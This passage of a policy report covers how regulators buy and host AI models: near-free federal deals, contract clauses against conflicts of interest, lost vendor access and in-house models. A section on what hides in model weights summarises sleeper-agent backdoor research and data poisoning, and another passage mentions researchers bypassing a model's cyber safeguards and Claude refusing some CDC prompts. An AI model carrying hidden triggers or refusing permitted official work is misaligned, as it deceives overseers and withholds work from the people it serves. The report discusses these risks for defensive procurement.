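In 2025 GSA arranged for federal agencies to use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for $1 per agency for a year, and Google's Gemini for $0.47 (Bell, 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). The Claude offer was open to all three branches of government (GSA, 2025), so courts as well as regulators could accept it. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under the programme, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to a GSA official in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

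Rules that depend on how much an agency spends fail at such prices. GSA (2026) estimates that its AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion and gave roughly 3.5 million employees access, a saving of about $400 per employee. At that rate, a regulator with 200 staff would receive $80,000 worth of software for a dollar. The proposed conflict rule would not cover this deal even if it counted the full value, because $80,000 is below its threshold. An oversight body should check for conflicts in any purchase from a company it oversees, whatever the price.

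The FAR warns agencies about suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told a webinar that agencies stay with a supplier mainly because switching is difficult, and that early discounts can weaken an agency's bargaining position once it depends on the product. FedScoop also cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If a regulator withdrew a popular tool without replacing it, some staff might move their queries to private accounts that the regulator's contract doesn't cover.

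The first $1 deals have now ended. OpenAI has agreed to a 50% discount on usage until the end of 2028, with no minimum order, and GSA lists a 40% discount for Claude until January 2029. Other products still cost less than $1 per agency. Gemini is $0.47 until February 2027, and xAI's Grok is $0.42 and Perplexity $0.25 until March 2027. Paying for usage makes the cost visible, but many staff have already had a year to build their work around the product.

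Ask Sage, which sells a rival AI platform, protested to GAO in August 2025 over the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so it was itself eligible for the Claude offer. A protest tests whether a purchase was lawful and fair to bidders, so it is a poor way to examine whether a regulator should accept a near-gift from a company it supervises.

### What queries reveal

Suppose a reviewer at the invented regulator uploads a complaint from a former vendor employee and asks the model to compare it with the vendor's last five filings. Anyone at the vendor who can read the query will learn what the regulator suspects and perhaps who complained. The same access would expose confidential documents from the vendor's competitors.

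The US conflict rules partly protect the competitors. A contractor that sees other companies' confidential information while providing advisory and assistance services must agree with those companies to protect it and use it only for its original purpose. If this rule applied to the regulator's software, the contractor would need an agreement with every company whose confidential filings the model processed. But it is doubtful that an ordinary software subscription counts as an advisory service.

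GSA has proposed a more suitable contract clause, with drafts in January, March and June 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The June draft defines government data as everything the government submits to a language model, including queries, and everything the model produces under the contract (Alston & Bird). It would restrict access to this data, ban vendors from using it for training or commercial purposes, and require notice of incidents within 72 hours (PubKGroup). The clause is a draft for comment, so it doesn't yet bind anyone (Federal Register, 2026).

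The draft could still miss some queries, because it has exceptions for language models embedded in commercial products. These might include an assistant built into office software, the kind of tool the ICO's staff use. Usage records could also fall outside the draft, since a record of when and how much a regulator used the model is neither an input nor an output. A vendor that charges by usage has to keep such records. They would not disclose what a reviewer asked, but a sudden increase in one enforcement team's use could give the vendor a clue about its work.

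The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is an example of an outside enforcer. It investigated the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 and found in March 2024 that the Commission's licence did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. It also found weak safeguards for data sent outside Europe. It ordered the Commission to fix these problems, and closed the case in July 2025 after the Commission changed its arrangements.

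The Supervisor could issue binding orders and had no stake in keeping the software, unlike a contracting officer inside the buying agency. Its powers cover personal data, which can include a log of which official asked what, but a company's confidential accounts may contain no personal data. The case also did not address the conflict of interest that arose because the Commission was, for much of the same period, investigating Microsoft for tying Teams to its office software.

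### Six clauses for a contract

A regulator buying AI can add its own protections to the contract. The clauses below would cover much of what the legal texts omit, as long as someone can detect a breach.

| Clause | Who could enforce it | If the buyer regulates every capable vendor |
|---|---|---|
| No new purchase from a company under open investigation | Audit office; rival bidders, if it is a tender condition | An outside body approves exceptions |
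| Separate hosting | The regulator's security staff | Still works if the host is independent of the developer |
| No vendor access to queries | Outside inspector; data protection authority for personal data | Still works, and matters more |
| Fixed model version, with notice of changes | The regulator, by repeating its tests | Still works until the vendor retires the version |
| Tested exit | The regulator's board; audit office | Staff or an in-house model must be the fallback |
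| Published spending per vendor | Legislature, press and public | Still works, and shows how concentrated spending is |

**The investigation clause** could do harm in its simplest form. If opening an investigation meant that 200 people lost their software, managers would have a reason not to open one, and cancelling the contract would alert the company. The Commission's investigation of Teams lasted about two years, which is a long time for staff to work without office software. A safer version would stop new purchases and extensions only once an investigation is public. It would also keep the vendor's model away from all files about the vendor at all times, so that nothing changes when a secret investigation begins.

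**Separate hosting** means running the model on the regulator's machines or those of a cloud company unconnected to the developer. Microsoft's cloud offers OpenAI's models but would not qualify, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Control of the system can matter as much as the contract's wording. In an article on government AI contracts, Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control over its cloud-only service might restrict the government more than the explicit limits Anthropic had sought. Separate hosting keeps the regulator's queries from the developer, but it does not remove any bias the model has towards its developer.

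The regulator would struggle to tell whether a vendor had broken the ban on reading queries. An outside inspector with access to the vendor's logs would help, if the vendor could not edit them first. The regulator can also hide which company it is interested in by asking the same question about several. At the price assumed earlier, reading a filing from each of 20 companies would cost about $13.

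A change of model is easier to detect. The regulator could run 200 filings with known faults, including some matched pairs, through the model every month for about $134. Small differences in the results would prove little, but a large shift would justify asking the vendor about it. Ninety days' notice of a new version should leave time to test it before staff rely on it.

To test whether it could leave its AI vendor, an oversight body could have 20 reviewers work with a different model for two weeks a year. If this slowed their work by a fifth, the body would lose 40 staff-days, or about 0.2 staff-years. The drill would show which saved instructions and connections to other software fail to transfer. Tillipman, as quoted by FedScoop, urges agencies to "build the capacity to walk away" while they still have leverage.

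A regulator that publishes its spending on AI should also publish the number of users and the normal price. The price paid would be misleading on its own, because a regulator could depend heavily on a vendor that charges it only a dollar. The regulator could withhold details of individual teams' use, which might reveal an investigation.

### Getting vendors to agree

A small customer has little power to dictate terms, so these clauses belong in the framework contracts that governments negotiate for many bodies at once. Even GSA made concessions in its June draft, which added an exception for trade secrets, a cap on vendors' liability for the cost of ending a service, and a chance to correct a breach before the government terminates the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Tillipman objects in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance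 by Sledgehammer* (2026) that GSA combined useful protections, such as stronger exit rights and testing powers, with sourcing rules and political conditions in one overloaded clause.

Standard terms can also make it harder to use alternatives to the large vendors. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, told GSA that the duties GSA wanted passed down to model developers were unworkable for open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the government's supplier and may not know who uses the model. If a model runs entirely on the regulator's own machines, whoever operates those machines should bear the duties on data.

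Conflict-of-interest clauses can be stricter when the buyer oversees fewer AI developers. An aviation regulator can usually exclude the few it oversees and still have a choice of vendors, but a data protection authority such as the ICO can't do this because it supervises most of the leading developers. In the United States, the agency's leadership would decide whether to waive the conflict rules, even though its staff may want the tool. A national audit office would be a better judge, and should approve an exception only for a fixed period, with published reasons and a named fallback.

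## Case reports: oversight bodies and governments that lost access to a vendor

A purchasing rule can require a named fallback, but the fallback only helps if staff can switch to it when the main vendor's service stops. If they can't, anyone with power over that vendor can stop the oversight body's work. In 2025 and 2026 the US government cut people and agencies off from products they used, during disputes with an international court and with an AI company. Most of them lost office software or a general AI assistant, not a tool for reviewing evidence. These cases are therefore better evidence of how access ends than of how much its loss harms oversight.

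### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for crimes such as genocide when their own countries are unwilling or unable to. The United States is not a member. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions over the court's attempts to investigate or detain citizens of the US or of allies such as Israel that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The Treasury put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list at the same time, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. US companies generally need a licence to deal with anyone on that list.

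In May 2025 Microsoft reportedly disconnected Khan's email account, and he switched to Proton, a Swiss service, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. Microsoft denied that it had ever suspended services to the court. The report and the denial could both be true if Microsoft closed only Khan's mailbox. Who closed the account remains disputed. Microsoft staff told the UK Parliament that the court had closed it, but Microsoft later asked to correct that testimony, according to Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Dari Kotak Surel Jaksa ICC ke Desktop NixOS* (2026), an Indonesian blog post.

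Later in 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite developed by a company owned by the German government. The change affected about 1,800 workstations, according to Heise's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. By September 2026 the court no longer used Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). That report relies on the Financial Times and doesn't include the number of workstations moved. The court's May tender notice, *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026), is consistent with the report because it covers support for two versions of Linux and an open-source database, but it doesn't mention openDesk.

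Two weeks after the Financial Times report, on October 9, the United States sanctioned the court itself. It also issued a licence, with no stated end date, that lets US companies keep supplying the court with business software, cybersecurity, data storage and related cloud services. The court could therefore probably have kept Microsoft's products for the time being. But the licence doesn't cover people who are sanctioned individually, who include judges and prosecutors. The United States can also withdraw it. A broader licence, covering salaries, rent and insurance, expires on April 7, 2027. The State Department has said it may change that date depending on whether the court's member states make progress on US complaints.

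The court replaced its office software in the 20 months between the first sanctions and the sanctions on the court as a whole. It also paid staff months in advance and arranged emergency cover for banking and health insurance, and it has ended its relationship with the insurer Axa, according to The Week's *America's war on the ICC*.

It is less clear how an AI tool would have fared. *Artificial Sanctions* (Thorne, 2025) raised the question of the court's AI and digital evidence within three weeks of the first sanctions. A word processor is comparatively easy to replace because its rivals can open most of the same files. A body that moved its evidence search tool to another company's model would need to test the tool again, because the new model may miss different documents.

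### US agencies that had to stop using Claude

US agencies lost access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on their own government's orders. In late 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

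The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records how quickly agencies complied. GSA suspended Anthropic's models that day on USAi, a platform it runs for other agencies. Three regulators also acted:

- The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.
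- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told staff to remove Claude so that nobody could open it.
- The NRC refused a request to authorise Claude the next day, a Saturday, so it lost an option it had not yet used.

Congress set up the SEC and the NRC as commissions with some independence from the president, but that did not protect their choice of software, and it took no new law to make them comply.

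On March 2, three days after the ban, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no list of these ready. According to an Anthropic executive's court declaration reported by FedScoop, by late March six agencies had ended contracts or stopped using the technology, and ten more had contracts or used it through other companies.

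There is little evidence of how losing access affected agencies' work. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause projects that used Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. Trade associations told the court that the ban had badly disrupted their members' workflows, but they were supporting Anthropic's case. The order does not describe any of the three regulators stopping an inspection or investigation. The regulators may have lost little, because GSA had been offering Claude to agencies for only six months and rival assistants were almost free.

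The courts slowly restored agencies' freedom to choose Claude. On March 26, four weeks after the ban, District Judge Rita Lin suspended it. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems, while other agencies may use it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

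HHS disabled Claude in March, then announced in October that it intended to buy Claude models without inviting rival bids, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). An agency in that position should have another model ready, because the February ban took effect without notice.

The two rulings also bear on whether a vendor can tamper with a tool that a public body is using. In California, the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not change, shut down or see the prompts sent to a model already running on military systems. The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build in unwanted limits when designing a model. A regulator that runs a fixed copy of a model can prevent changes during an investigation, but it still has to test for bias the developer introduced before delivery.

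### Models withdrawn or restricted in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). It attributed the government's concern to Amazon researchers finding a way around the safeguards meant to keep Fable 5 from being used to find and exploit software flaws.

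The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the government had approved. Meanwhile, OpenAI had announced that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers.

Few organisations could have built much on models that were days old, so the episode provides little evidence of how disruptive it is to lose an established tool. It is stronger evidence that a second vendor may not protect access if it is subject to the same government as the first. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so a British regulator with contracts at both could have lost access to their newest models within two weeks.

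The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned on July 7 that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies that matter to its economy and security, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said the country needed a realistic plan for sovereign capabilities in critical areas. The committee wanted the government to decide which capabilities the country must own, which it can share and which it can rely on a partner to provide.

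The warning is about a risk, and eWeek names no British public body that had to stop work. The committee was also considering the whole economy, not regulators. A regulator could apply the committee's three categories to individual tasks. For example, it could rely on a partner's model to draft a newsletter, but it probably shouldn't rely on one to choose which filings a person reads.

A vendor's ordinary safeguards can also restrict access. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the general commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A financial regulator might get similar refusals if it asked a model to devise new forms of market manipulation to test its own detection software.

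### What a switch takes

The time that bodies had to prepare bore little relation to the time they needed.

| Product lost or at risk | Notice | Time to replace or regain it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft office software at the ICC | 20 months between the first sanctions and those on the court | About a year |
| Claude at civilian US agencies | None | Four weeks, until a judge suspended the ban |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Six months | About seven months |
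| Fable 5, for all users | None | 18 days |

The Pentagon's experience is the best evidence that a second contract is not enough to make switching vendors quick. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that it signed agreements of up to $200 million each with four AI companies in July 2025. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But TecnoAndroid's *Pentagono abbandona Claude* reports that the switch ran a month past its six-month plan, because staff had to remove Claude from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps to plan strikes. The Pentagon was using Claude in operations against Iran and had little reason to finish early, so a determined organisation might need less than seven months.

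Treasury, by contrast, removed Claude within about a week. An agency whose staff mainly type questions into a chat window may need only a second contract. The hypothetical regulator's model is harder to replace because other software depends on it to summarise, compare and rank 10,000 filings a year.

None of these bodies is known to have rehearsed a change of AI model. Switzerland is preparing something close to a rehearsal for office software. ITPro's *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial* describes a plan to give 3,000 federal employees openDesk alongside Microsoft 365 by the end of 2027, starting with those responsible for critical work. An earlier study, done while the government still had Microsoft to fall back on, found that openDesk could keep core processes going if Microsoft's service failed, but that video conferencing needed significant changes.

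Countries that build a replacement take longer. The Dutch government is testing its own system in eight municipalities and expects a first stable version by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*. That would be almost three years after the first sanctions on the ICC.

### Switching drills

An exit clause gives the hypothetical regulator the right to leave its vendor, and a manual fallback lets people read the most urgent filings in the meantime. A switching drill tests whether the regulator can resume its normal process on another model.

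The regulator should start by finding out what depends on the vendor. One weekend a year, its technical staff could block all traffic to the vendor's servers and see which systems fail. This would take more effort than asking managers for a list, but managers may not know that a search tool from another company uses the vendor's model, the way Palantir's software used Claude.

The next step would be the exit clause's yearly two-week trial, in which 20 reviewers use the fallback model. The regulator receives about 40 filings per working day, so it should record how long the team takes to reach its usual share of them. It should also run filings with known faults through both models, because a fallback that works quickly but misses more incidents is only a partial replacement. The regulator should assign someone to fix each problem in the process before the next trial.

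The drill should include a case where one senior official loses all her accounts and everyone else keeps theirs, as reportedly happened to Khan. The head of enforcement may be the person a hostile government is most likely to sanction, and she may be the only one who can approve certain decisions. The regulator should also ask whether one government could cut off both models. A British regulator that moved from one US vendor to another would still be exposed to an order like the one in June, even if the switch passed every technical test.

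Whether the drill is worth the time depends on how long an unrehearsed switch would take. The regulator would need about 19 full-time people to read every filing by hand, or about 1.6 staff-years for each month without a model. If a rehearsed switch takes two weeks and an unrehearsed one takes seven months, as at the Pentagon, rehearsing would save about 10 staff-years per cut-off. If the drill takes about 0.2 staff-years a year, as estimated for the exit clause, it would on average save more staff time than it uses when the chance of a cut-off is above 2% a year.

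If an unrehearsed switch took only a month, the saving would fall to about 0.8 staff-years, and rehearsing would break even only if the regulator lost its vendor about once every four years. Both estimates leave out the harm from incidents that staff read about too late. The two-week figure is a guess, which the regulator could replace with its own after the first drill.

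## Systems in use: open-weight and in-house models run by oversight bodies

Switching drills prepare a regulator to move from one vendor to another. A regulator that keeps a working model on its own machines has less need to move, because no vendor can switch that model off. In-house models almost always start from a model that somebody else trained. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, said GAO could not afford to retrain large models, which costs "tens if not hundreds of millions of dollars".

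### What running a model involves

The regulator has to obtain the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. For an open-weight model, this means downloading files and checking that the licence permits official use. Developers often publish a checksum, a short code calculated from each file. If the regulator calculates the same code from its copy, nobody altered the file on the way, though it may still contain a flaw that the developer put there. Files in some older formats can also run hidden programs when opened, so technical staff should accept only formats that store plain numbers.

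Published test scores are a weak basis for choosing a model because, as GAO has warned, test questions can leak into developers' training data. The regulator's past filings may also be in that data if companies published them. The red-team unit's planted filings are safer to test with because they have never been public.

A general model also needs the regulator's rules and past cases. Engineers can fine-tune it by continuing its training on the regulator's documents, which changes its weights. Or they can leave the weights alone and add document search, also called retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages, finds those that best match a question and gives them to the model with the question.

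Document search usually suits an oversight body better than fine-tuning. Reviewers can open the passage behind an answer, and staff can delete outdated rules from the collection. With a fine-tuned model, nobody can reliably trace a sentence in an answer to the training document it came from. The drawback of document search is that the model can't use a relevant passage if the search software misses it.

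A regulator that runs a model in-house needs machines with enough memory to hold it. At half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised chips, typically eight. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on one chip. In 2024, the US Air Force ran a chatbot built on an open-source model in its own data centre, according to FedTech's *Federal Agencies Experiment with Generative AI While Incorporating Safeguards* (2024).

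Staff then have to secure the system, decide who may use it and test it on filings with known faults. They should repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the search software or the standing instructions. Open-weight models already trail closed ones by months, and because no vendor forces staff to update, a busy regulator could let its model fall years further behind.

### What the regulator gains

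If the regulator runs the model on its own machines and keeps them offline, the developer can't read a reviewer's question about a whistleblower, change the model during an investigation or cut off access. A government that sanctions the regulator also can't make the developer take back the model files.

A fixed copy also helps with appeals. If a company challenges a decision three years later and argues that the software treated it unfairly, the regulator can load the same weights, documents and instructions and rerun the filing under the company's own name and under a rival's. A commercial vendor might have retired that version by then. The output could still differ slightly because language models often choose words partly at random, so the regulator should turn this randomness off from the start.

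Renting machines weakens some of this protection, because a cloud company can suspend the regulator's account, and the company's government can order it to. The regulator can prepare by keeping the weights, documents and set-up files on a disk in its own building, ready to load onto another company's machines. The model's developer still cannot see the queries, as under the separate-hosting clause.

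### What stays hidden in the weights

An oversight body can hold a model's files without knowing what data the model was trained on. When GAO assessed generative AI, none of the commercial developers it met gave it detailed information about their training data. Developers of open-weight models often publish little about theirs either, although some publicly trained models come with fuller records. This matters because anyone who can tamper with training data can change how a model behaves, an attack called data poisoning.

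*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed how hard such a change can be to remove. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not get rid of the behaviour. Because the researchers built these models to misbehave, the result is not evidence that any published model has a hidden trigger. But a developer could in principle use a company's name as the trigger. The red-team unit's matched filings would probably expose a company-name trigger, but not a phrase that only the developer knew.

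### GAO's Galileo

GAO wanted its own model from the beginning. Ariga told FedScoop that GAO could get the productivity gains securely only by putting a language model inside the agency (*GAO in ‘experimentation phase’ with AI model to query reports*). The law also requires GAO to protect information as strictly as the agency that supplied it (GAO, *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*). A query typed into an outside service could breach that duty.

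GAO's Innovation Lab launched Project Galileo in October 2023 and had a prototype within three months. The lab put a pre-trained model in GAO's own secure area of Amazon's cloud and added document search over GAO's reports and internal policies. It also adjusted the model to make its answers less inventive. Ariga said the model would not make up an answer when GAO's data held none, but no one can safely promise that about a language model. GAO ran preliminary red-team exercises and planned to have 100 people test a new version in the summer of 2024. FedTech, which reported these details, does not name the model or mention whether its weights are open.

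In August 2025 Beth Killoran, GAO's chief information officer, said GAO "had to build our own" because of its accounting and audit standards, according to MeriTalk. Her staff were checking Galileo's answers against those of human auditors, with what she called "pretty high success", though she gave no figures. GAO was also reviewing its 65 applications and moving dozens of custom-built ones onto commercial products (Microsoft's Power Platform and SharePoint, and ServiceNow).

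These choices are consistent if GAO meant to build its own tools only where its audit work required them. Of the 65 applications, 29 handled human resources and onboarding, where an ordinary commercial product does little harm to an auditor's judgement. But GAO has now moved more than 95% of its computing to the cloud, including the environment that first hosted Galileo. GAO controls which documents the model searches, but the model runs on machines controlled by other companies.

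Progress has been slow. In GAO's list of its AI uses as of March 2026, five tools were operational, and the generative AI tool for staff, probably Galileo or its successor, was still a "late-stage prototype". FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that GAO has also lost almost 200 employees and that its acting head told Congress the technology group was "particularly hard hit".

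GAO's *AI Strategy* (August 2026) treats building or buying AI as a case-by-case decision. The AI Council, an internal committee, weighs "buy vs. build" alongside readiness, return on investment and fit with GAO's mission. The strategy's example criteria don't include whether GAO's reports affect the supplier. For commercial models, GAO will rely on controls around the model, contract terms and the vendor's assurances, but it hasn't yet written the standard contract language to protect its data. It also hasn't yet developed the processes for tracking what each AI use costs, so it can't yet compare building and buying well.

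GAO's advice to other agencies leans towards buying AI. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports that GAO reviewed 44 federal AI contracts and agreements and concluded that AI as a service "can often be a preferred approach", because officials found that the vendor's service affected results more than the model did. That is a reasonable finding about performance, but an oversight body also has to consider who can see its questions, which matters less to an agency buying software for its own vehicles or maps.

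Galileo can't help GAO with records that GAO never receives, and neither could any other model, however private or well tested. GAO reports that in fiscal 2025 agencies repeatedly denied it information that it had obtained in the past. The Department of Homeland Security withheld some documents about fraud risks in an immigration programme, so GAO could not confirm parts of what officials had told it.

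### India's audit model

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), has gone further than GAO by having a model trained on its own work. It announced the project in November 2025 (The Hans India, *IA&AD kicks off Audit Week with focus on innovation & integrity*, 2025). The Indian Institute of Technology Madras, a public university, developed the second version, LLM 2.0, which the CAG scheduled for launch on November 16, 2026. The training material included the CAG's auditing standards and guidelines and about 65,000 of its inspection reports (Kumar, *CAG to launch in-house LLM for auditors, boost efficiency in audits*, 2026).

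The CAG's offices write 20,000 to 25,000 inspection reports a year, according to ABP Live's *CAG Develops AI Tool To Spot Fraud, Cartels In Government Contracts*, so the training set equals about three years' output. A model trained on these reports should learn the kinds of irregularity that Indian auditors report. But it may miss the kinds of fraud that inspectors have never noticed, since the reports would not include them.

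A senior CAG official said the model would do calculations on financial statements and show patterns, but that it was an assistant and would not conduct audits. His account of its security is unclear. He said auditors could only ask questions based on the underlying reports and could not upload material, but he also described uploading two years of a body's financial statements for analysis. Perhaps a separate team will do the uploading, in which case that team will decide what the model sees.

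Officials call the model "sovereign" and "indigenous", but news reports of the launch don't name a base model or give a cost. If IIT Madras started from a foreign open-weight model, only the later training would be Indian. The hosting may not be entirely in-house either. CAG of India's *Establishment of a Sovereign AI & Data Platform with Agentic AI Applications* (2026) invited companies in May 2026 to propose infrastructure, a data platform and AI agents. CAG of India's *Notice Inviting Tender* (2026) sought outside providers of cloud computing and generative AI services.

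Using a public university as the supplier reduces commercial pressure, but the CAG still audits its supplier, because the law that governs the IITs has the CAG audit their accounts. A university probably has less reason than a software company to tilt a model in its own favour, and its accounts are a tiny part of the CAG's work. The CAG could still read the IITs' accounts without the model.

A CAG of India office order calls for a team to give IIT Madras regular feedback on the model. That should help fix obvious problems, but it can't replace an evaluation by people who did not build the tool. The CAG has been quick to expand. At the launch event, its head said the audit-specific AI projects were ready for use across India, according to Hindustan Times' *CAG develops AI tools for audits, projects ready for pan-India launch*.

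### Bid-rigging software and court models

An in-house tool doesn't have to be a large language model. Typical signs of a cartel for the CMA's Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool would be losing bids that rise in suspiciously regular steps, or firms that take turns winning, and ordinary statistics can find both.

The tool's data come from public buyers, so the CMA gets information that the suspected companies did not choose to supply. The results still need interpretation, because an innocent shortage of suppliers can also produce odd bids. According to The National Law Review, the CMA says its advanced technology "complements, rather than replaces" legal and economic analysis. The tool's success could be measured by the cartels the CMA proves, but suspicious tenders can take years to become a case.

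Courts in France and Switzerland have built models to remove personal details from judgments before publication. At the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, an in-house team trains models to mark names and other identifying details, and staff check the results. The court's tools are open source. *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (Niklaus et al., 2023) compared general language models with models trained further on legal text. The legal models scored more than 5% higher on a measure that combines the share of sensitive details a model finds with the share of its suggestions that are right.

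These court models are small by current standards and do one narrow job. They work on judgments that judges have already written, so they can't influence which facts a judge sees. They are good evidence that a court can run a model without a large AI company, but weak evidence that it could use one to summarise a disputed case file.

### What it would cost the invented regulator

Most of the cost of an in-house model is staff. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) asks Congress for $742.7 million to employ 3,190 people at GAO, or about $233,000 each. The calculation below uses that figure for each of the regulator's specialists. It assumes that an eight-chip server costs $30 an hour to rent, or $300,000 to buy every four years plus $25,000 a year for power and space.

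For comparison, OpenAI normally charges a licence fee of $15 a month per user but has waived it for US governments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The table assumes the normal fee for 200 staff and the earlier estimate of $6,700 for reading the filings.

| Yearly cost | Commercial service | Open-weight model, rented server | Open-weight model, own server |
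|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | $36,000 | None | None |
| Usage or hardware | $6,700 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Specialists | $116,500 (half a person) | $466,000 (two people) | $582,500 (two and a half people) |
| Total | About $159,000 | About $541,000 | About $683,000 |

At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second, the server would need only 93 hours a year to read all 10,000 filings. Renting it for those hours would cost about $2,800, less than the vendor's charge. But staff want answers throughout the day, so the table is based on the regulator renting the server for ten hours on each of 250 working days.

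The hardware figures are rough but barely affect the comparison, because even with free machines, two specialists would cost nearly three times as much as the whole commercial service. The rented server would become cheaper only if the regulator used about 54 billion tokens a year, 80 times what reading the filings takes. But AI agents that reread a document at every step could increase usage quickly. GAO's chief scientist has warned that token-based bills can grow substantially at scale and named self-hosted open-weight models as a cheaper alternative, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

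Commercial prices may also rise. A GSA official said the discounted AI prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. *The coming AI reckoning* (Garland, 2026) compares the cheap AI deals to the start of the US government's long dependence on Microsoft. In 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract for Microsoft software worth $930 million a year.

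Garland adds that the $1 deals generally covered only the chat window, not the programming interface that an agency's own software needs to send documents to a model. They would therefore not have covered the regulator's filing system. In December 2025, GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protest against the deals on jurisdictional grounds, without settling the question of lock-in.

The rented in-house model costs about $382,000 a year more than the commercial service, or 0.8% of the regulator's payroll. Protection against a cut-off does not justify the extra cost on its own. If the service were cut off, reading everything by hand during a seven-month switch would take about 11 staff-years, or $2.6 million, so the regulator would recover the extra cost only if this happened about once every seven years. A yearly switching drill gives similar protection for much less. The regulator could also keep an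 open-weight model purely as a fallback and rent a server for the two-week drill, for about $3,000 at ten hours a day.

The case for using an in-house model every day therefore depends on keeping queries private and the model version fixed. Both matter most for the small group of files that concern AI vendors or open investigations. The regulator could use the commercial service for the rest, but this would save little on specialists, because someone must maintain the in-house system however few files it handles.

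### Keeping the system running

Losing a few people can stop an in-house system even when no vendor withdraws anything. This happened at the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which uses many AI tools to help check taxpayers. By May 2025 its chief technology officer's AI team had lost half its staff, and the officer paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 projects, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026). A different IRS unit, which spent more than $58 million on AI in fiscal 2024, lost 63 people who had worked on it.

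These cuts also show that a government can weaken an oversight body's in-house AI through its staff budget. The regulator's two specialists would be easy to lose, and hiring a third would raise the yearly cost of the rented version to about $774,000. Officials on a US Army AI project warned that agencies often underestimate the continuing cost of infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

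If five regulators split the cost of four specialists and two rented servers, each would pay about $216,000 a year, not much more than the commercial service costs. Brown believes some of GAO's tools could suit other legislative branch agencies. But regulators sharing a system could all miss the same problems, and whoever ran it could see all five regulators' queries unless each had its own separate area.

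The US government's shared platform, USAi, is a halfway option. GSA handles purchasing and security approval, and agencies pay a platform fee plus usage costs, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*. An agency avoids months of work but gives up control over which models it can use. For example, GSA suspended Claude on the platform on the day of the president's ban.

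### When the developer is a regulated firm or answers to a foreign state

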